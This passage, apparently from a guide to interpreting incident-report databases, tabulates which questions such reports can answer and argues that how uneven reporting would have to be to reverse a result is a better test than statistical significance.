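| Has this kind of failure ever happened? | One well-documented report is enough |
| Which class has the most reports in this database? | A direct answer, after removing duplicates |
| Which class is the most common in the world? | An answer only if the lead is larger than any plausible difference in reporting rates |
| Is one product safer than another? | No answer without figures on use and evidence that people report both equally well |
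| Is a class of incident becoming more common? | An answer only if use, publicity, definitions and reporting habits stayed about the same |
| Did an update make a product worse? | A reason to investigate, if reports jump soon after the update and no publicity explains it |

A large difference is more convincing than a small one, partly because reporting would have to be more uneven to reverse it. With thousands of reports, a difference of two percentage points can be far too large to be due to chance and still disappear if people report one class slightly more readily than the other. The tipping point, which is how uneven the reporting would have to be to reverse the result, is therefore a better test than statistical significance.
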